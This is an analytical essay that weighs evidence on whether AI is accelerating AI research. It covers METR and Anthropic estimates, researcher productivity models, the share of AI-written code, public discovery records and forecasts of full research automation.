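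Anthropic had reached a similar estimate. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. This agreement only mildly supports METR's conclusion, because both estimates come from Anthropic's data.

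### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Researchers have to speed up by more than model progress does, because their work is only one source of that progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure in three steps.

Training compute kept growing at roughly its old rate, so the extra progress must have come from better algorithms. Cotra estimates that algorithms improved about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

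We can check this roughly with the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use, where 6.5 points on the index correspond to 2.7 times as much effective compute. If Anthropic's version has the same scale, 15 points a year means about a tenfold gain in effective compute, and 29 points means nearly a ninetyfold gain. If training compute triples every year, algorithms supplied the rest, a 3.5-fold gain per year before October 2025 and a 29-fold gain per year since. The doubling time for algorithmic efficiency would then have fallen from about six and a half months to about two and a half, making progress 2.7 times as fast. A 29-fold gain in one year is so large that some of it may instead come from training on tasks like those in the benchmarks.

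Next, Cotra assumes that labor and compute for experiments matter equally, so the pace of research grows with the square root of labor. Allowing for uncertainty, she takes algorithmic progress to be two to three times as fast, which requires labor to be four to nine times as productive. Finally, faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping the pace takes even more labor. She arrives at about a tenfold gain in productivity, close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff report informally.

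A tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with how much people still do. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published on November 30, 2026, agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. But people still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results are worth pursuing. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers see "signs of life".

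If setting priorities and judging results once took more than a tenth of researchers' time, and still takes as long, their work can't have become ten times as fast. But AI may also speed up these decisions by collecting and summarizing the evidence. The tenfold estimate also depends heavily on Cotra's assumptions. If labor has a weight of 0.55 rather than 0.5, making algorithmic progress 2.7 times as fast takes about six times as much labor instead of seven, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find.

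### More code than research

Anthropic's figures for code are the clearest evidence of how much work people have handed over to AI. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Engineers do more than write code, and AI may use more lines to do the same job. People also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. In one case, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But nobody was going to spend four years on it, so the fixes were worth much less than four years of an engineer's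 ordinary work.

METR (2026) distinguishes speed from value in its survey of people who use AI tools. Speed is how much faster someone completes the tasks they now do, and value is how much more useful their work is overall. Speed can rise much more than value if people switch to tasks that AI does quickly.

Thomas Kwa of METR, in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (July 2026), estimated what the extra code implies. In his simplest model, research output is

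*U* = *M*^β,

where *M* is the increase in code and β is the share of time researchers used to spend coding. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, each researcher becomes about 2.8 times as productive, even if AI does nothing to help with the other half of the job.

The result changes little if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. But if research needed them in strictly fixed proportions, researchers would have no reason to write more than twice as much code, because they would have no other work to combine with the rest. So if the extra code is useful, an eightfold increase is evidence against a strict bottleneck.

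If AI makes code more verbose, the estimate of researchers' productivity should be lower. In an earlier METR experiment, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines as those who couldn't, though this figure was very uncertain. Correcting for this by dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 gives an estimate that researchers are about twice as productive. Kwa's central estimate, which allows for several such problems, is that they are 2.5 times as productive.

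This is much less than Cotra's tenfold. Kwa quotes a rule from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that gives labor a weight of 0.55 in the pace of research. By that rule, making researchers 2.5 times as productive would make algorithmic progress about 1.7 times as fast. With the same assumptions about compute as before, the models would improve about 1.35 times as fast. That is close to the bottom of METR's range and to the 1.4 for all developers. The estimate may be below 1.9 partly because Kwa used figures from the second quarter and counted only the gain from coding agents. But it also gives some reason to think that 1.9 is too high.

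People's own estimates can't settle the difference. In March 2026, the median of 130 Anthropic researchers said that AI made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI was as useful to Anthropic as having everyone work at four times normal speed, including in meetings. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely. In the METR experiment, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. Those developers had much weaker tools than Anthropic's researchers and less practice with them, but their mistake shows how unreliable such impressions can be.

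Anthropic has also found that human code review has become a bottleneck, so it now has Claude read every proposed change as well. In a test on past incidents at its chatbot site, automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. One of METR's *Notes* from March 2026 reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard coding benchmark's automated tests. Anthropic's figures count only merged code, so they leave out rejected changes, but they don't account for the time people spent reviewing those changes.

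### The public record of discoveries

Faster research should eventually show up outside the laboratories too. In August 2026 METR published *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, the survey that includes the Jacobian counterexample. It covers public records in three areas. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The sharpest rise was in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker might exploit.

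| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026, up to the date shown | 2026 findings credited to AI or AI-security firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (June 24) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (August 5) | at least 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | 26 |

These counts overstate the practical change. Severe vulnerabilities generally increased less than minor ones. In the first half of 2026, newly recorded vulnerabilities rose by 45% compared with the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by only 10%. Exploitation often comes months or years after discovery, so that gap may narrow.

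The evidence for mathematics was weaker. New combinatorics preprints roughly doubled between January and July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries, so METR also counted solutions to problems on established lists. One list, by the mathematician Ben Green, has 100 open problems in several fields. People solved just under two of these a year from 2019 to 2025, and had solved or partly solved three more since December 2025, two with AI. Progress on a list of 78 problems in computational geometry did not speed up.

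The mathematical evidence is much stronger now. In August METR listed six of the seven Millennium Prize problems as open. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. In November AI was also responsible for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Two problems are too few to measure a rate precisely, but people had solved only one Millennium problem since the list appeared in 2000.

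In the third area, making algorithms more efficient, METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven records it examined:

- Five AI contributions to the nanoGPT speed record, for training a small language model, made up only a small share of the total progress.
- An AI system cut the CIFAR-10 record by about 23%, which is not unusual in that contest's history.
- Gurobi, a commercial program that solves scheduling and planning problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its last four annual releases, and the company credited none of the gains to AI.
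- The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. Only one change credited a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster.

One of the seven records, the matrix-multiplication exponent, has changed completely since then. The exponent describes how the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices. The six improvements after 2010 had lowered the best known value by only 0.0024, to 2.3713. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, November 2026) describes OpenAI's AI-generated proof that the exact value is 9/4, or 2.25. This reduction is about 50 times as large as the previous six together. The proof also ends the record, because it shows that no method can have a lower exponent.

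This corrects the survey, but most of its third finding still holds. The exponent result is a theorem about very large matrices, and a computer can check the proof without timing any software. It is more like the mathematical problems than like Stockfish or nanoGPT, where somebody has to improve a working program.

### Why progress was uneven

METR suggests four reasons for the uneven results. People may have spent more on AI in some areas, AI may be better suited to some kinds of work, developers may be keeping some discoveries secret, and some records may be poor measures.

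The rise in vulnerabilities found is consistent with greater spending on AI. Anthropic alone has pledged up to $100 million worth of AI use to find and fix them. In the cost model, such spending pays for more trials, even if each is no more likely to succeed. Extra trials are also unusually productive in the search for vulnerabilities, because there are many programs to search and finding a flaw in one doesn't make it harder to find a flaw in another. A new speed record, however, has to beat every earlier improvement, so ten times the effort might find ten times as many flaws but could lower a record only slightly. Comparing the two series therefore exaggerates how much better AI is at security.

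The quality of the scores explains less than we might expect, since a working exploit, a checked proof and a carefully timed training run all leave little doubt about success. The computing time needed for a trial doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 result either, because training takes about two seconds. It probably matters more for Stockfish, which gains about one rating point a week, while even a match of 20,000 games has a random error of around two points. Finding many small improvements therefore takes a huge number of games.

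The speed records are most likely limited by a lack of easy improvements. Experts have worked on these small programs for years, so a new change is unlikely to help, however well an agent understands the code. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek said that people had used many tokens on nanoGPT with "not much coming out of it yet". This may only show that these tasks have little room left for improvement, though it resembles a stall.

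Secrecy could explain why Anthropic sped up while the public records did not. Laboratories have reported a few gains, such as AlphaEvolve's savings at Google and a 15% improvement in how efficiently an OpenAI model generates text, but they have good reason to hide others. Laboratories may also have better tools than outsiders. Anthropic limited the help that its public Claude Fable 5 gives with developing frontier language models, so outsiders can't use its full ability for the work METR wanted to measure. This explanation could reconcile METR's two findings, but it is also convenient for anyone who believes in rapid progress, because outsiders can't check for secret discoveries.

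### What forecasters make of it

Anthropic expects AI to keep making its own development more efficient while people still choose the direction and judge the results. It considers a stall possible but unlikely, since every capability it can measure has followed the same rising curve so far. It relies almost entirely on new data, but accepts one lesson from earlier bottlenecks, that speeding up one part of a process can shift the delay to another, as happened with code review.

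A trend that hasn't slowed yet is only limited evidence that it will continue. Koza's group also got better results as its computers became faster, mostly on circuits that a simulator could score, but genetic programming never produced large general programs. Anthropic can likewise measure only the capabilities that somebody has found a way to score. But language models have improved at a much wider range of tasks than genetic programming did, so a limit in one field is less likely to apply to all of them.

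Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's essay, puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more in his newsletter piece *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026). Greenblatt is more cautious. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his estimate for full automation by the same date from about 15% to just under 30%. He expects the strongest short-term gains on large software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check. He therefore accepts the recent evidence but still sees two of the old limits, the cost of trials and the difficulty of specifying success, as constraints. He had also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which is below METR's estimate.

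Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outside readers can't examine the evidence that matters most for this forecast. Compounding would also require progress to keep speeding up, and a straight line fitted to the public index's scores since October 2025 shows only that progress became faster.

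Lambert expects friction to grow with each gain. This is the main lesson of the earlier systems, from AM's lengthening definitions to the shrinking improvements in Ning and colleagues' training runs. Cotra's calculation also accounts for this by raising the labor required as ideas get harder. She and Lambert disagree about whether AI's help will grow faster than the friction. It apparently did at Anthropic over the past year, but one year is too short to establish a long-run trend.

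The technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that the feedback is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. Like Lambert, he expects each round of improvement to produce a smaller one. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at a gain in research productivity of about 15% per index point, so a shortfall of five to ten times would mean an actual gain of 1.5–3%. Over 29 points, that would make research 1.5 to 2.4 times as productive. The upper figure is close to what the recent pace requires, but at the lower figure much of the acceleration would need another cause, contrary to METR's 80% estimate. Even if METR is right about the past year, the feedback could still be too weak to keep progress accelerating.

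AI's results in mathematics led the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to shorten his forecasts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel wrote that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. The results are strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat known ideas, but weaker evidence about AI research, because a proof can be checked exactly without a training run. To apply them to AI research, Patel has to assume that the cost of experiments and the lack of good scores won't hold the field back for long.

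Ege Erdil has the longest forecast here. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but still put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. A date as late as 2040 makes most sense if experiments, data or some other slow part of the work still limits progress after AI has become good at everything else. METR's public findings can't rule that out, because Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout the year METR studied, which leaves little indication of how fast AI could improve without that growth.
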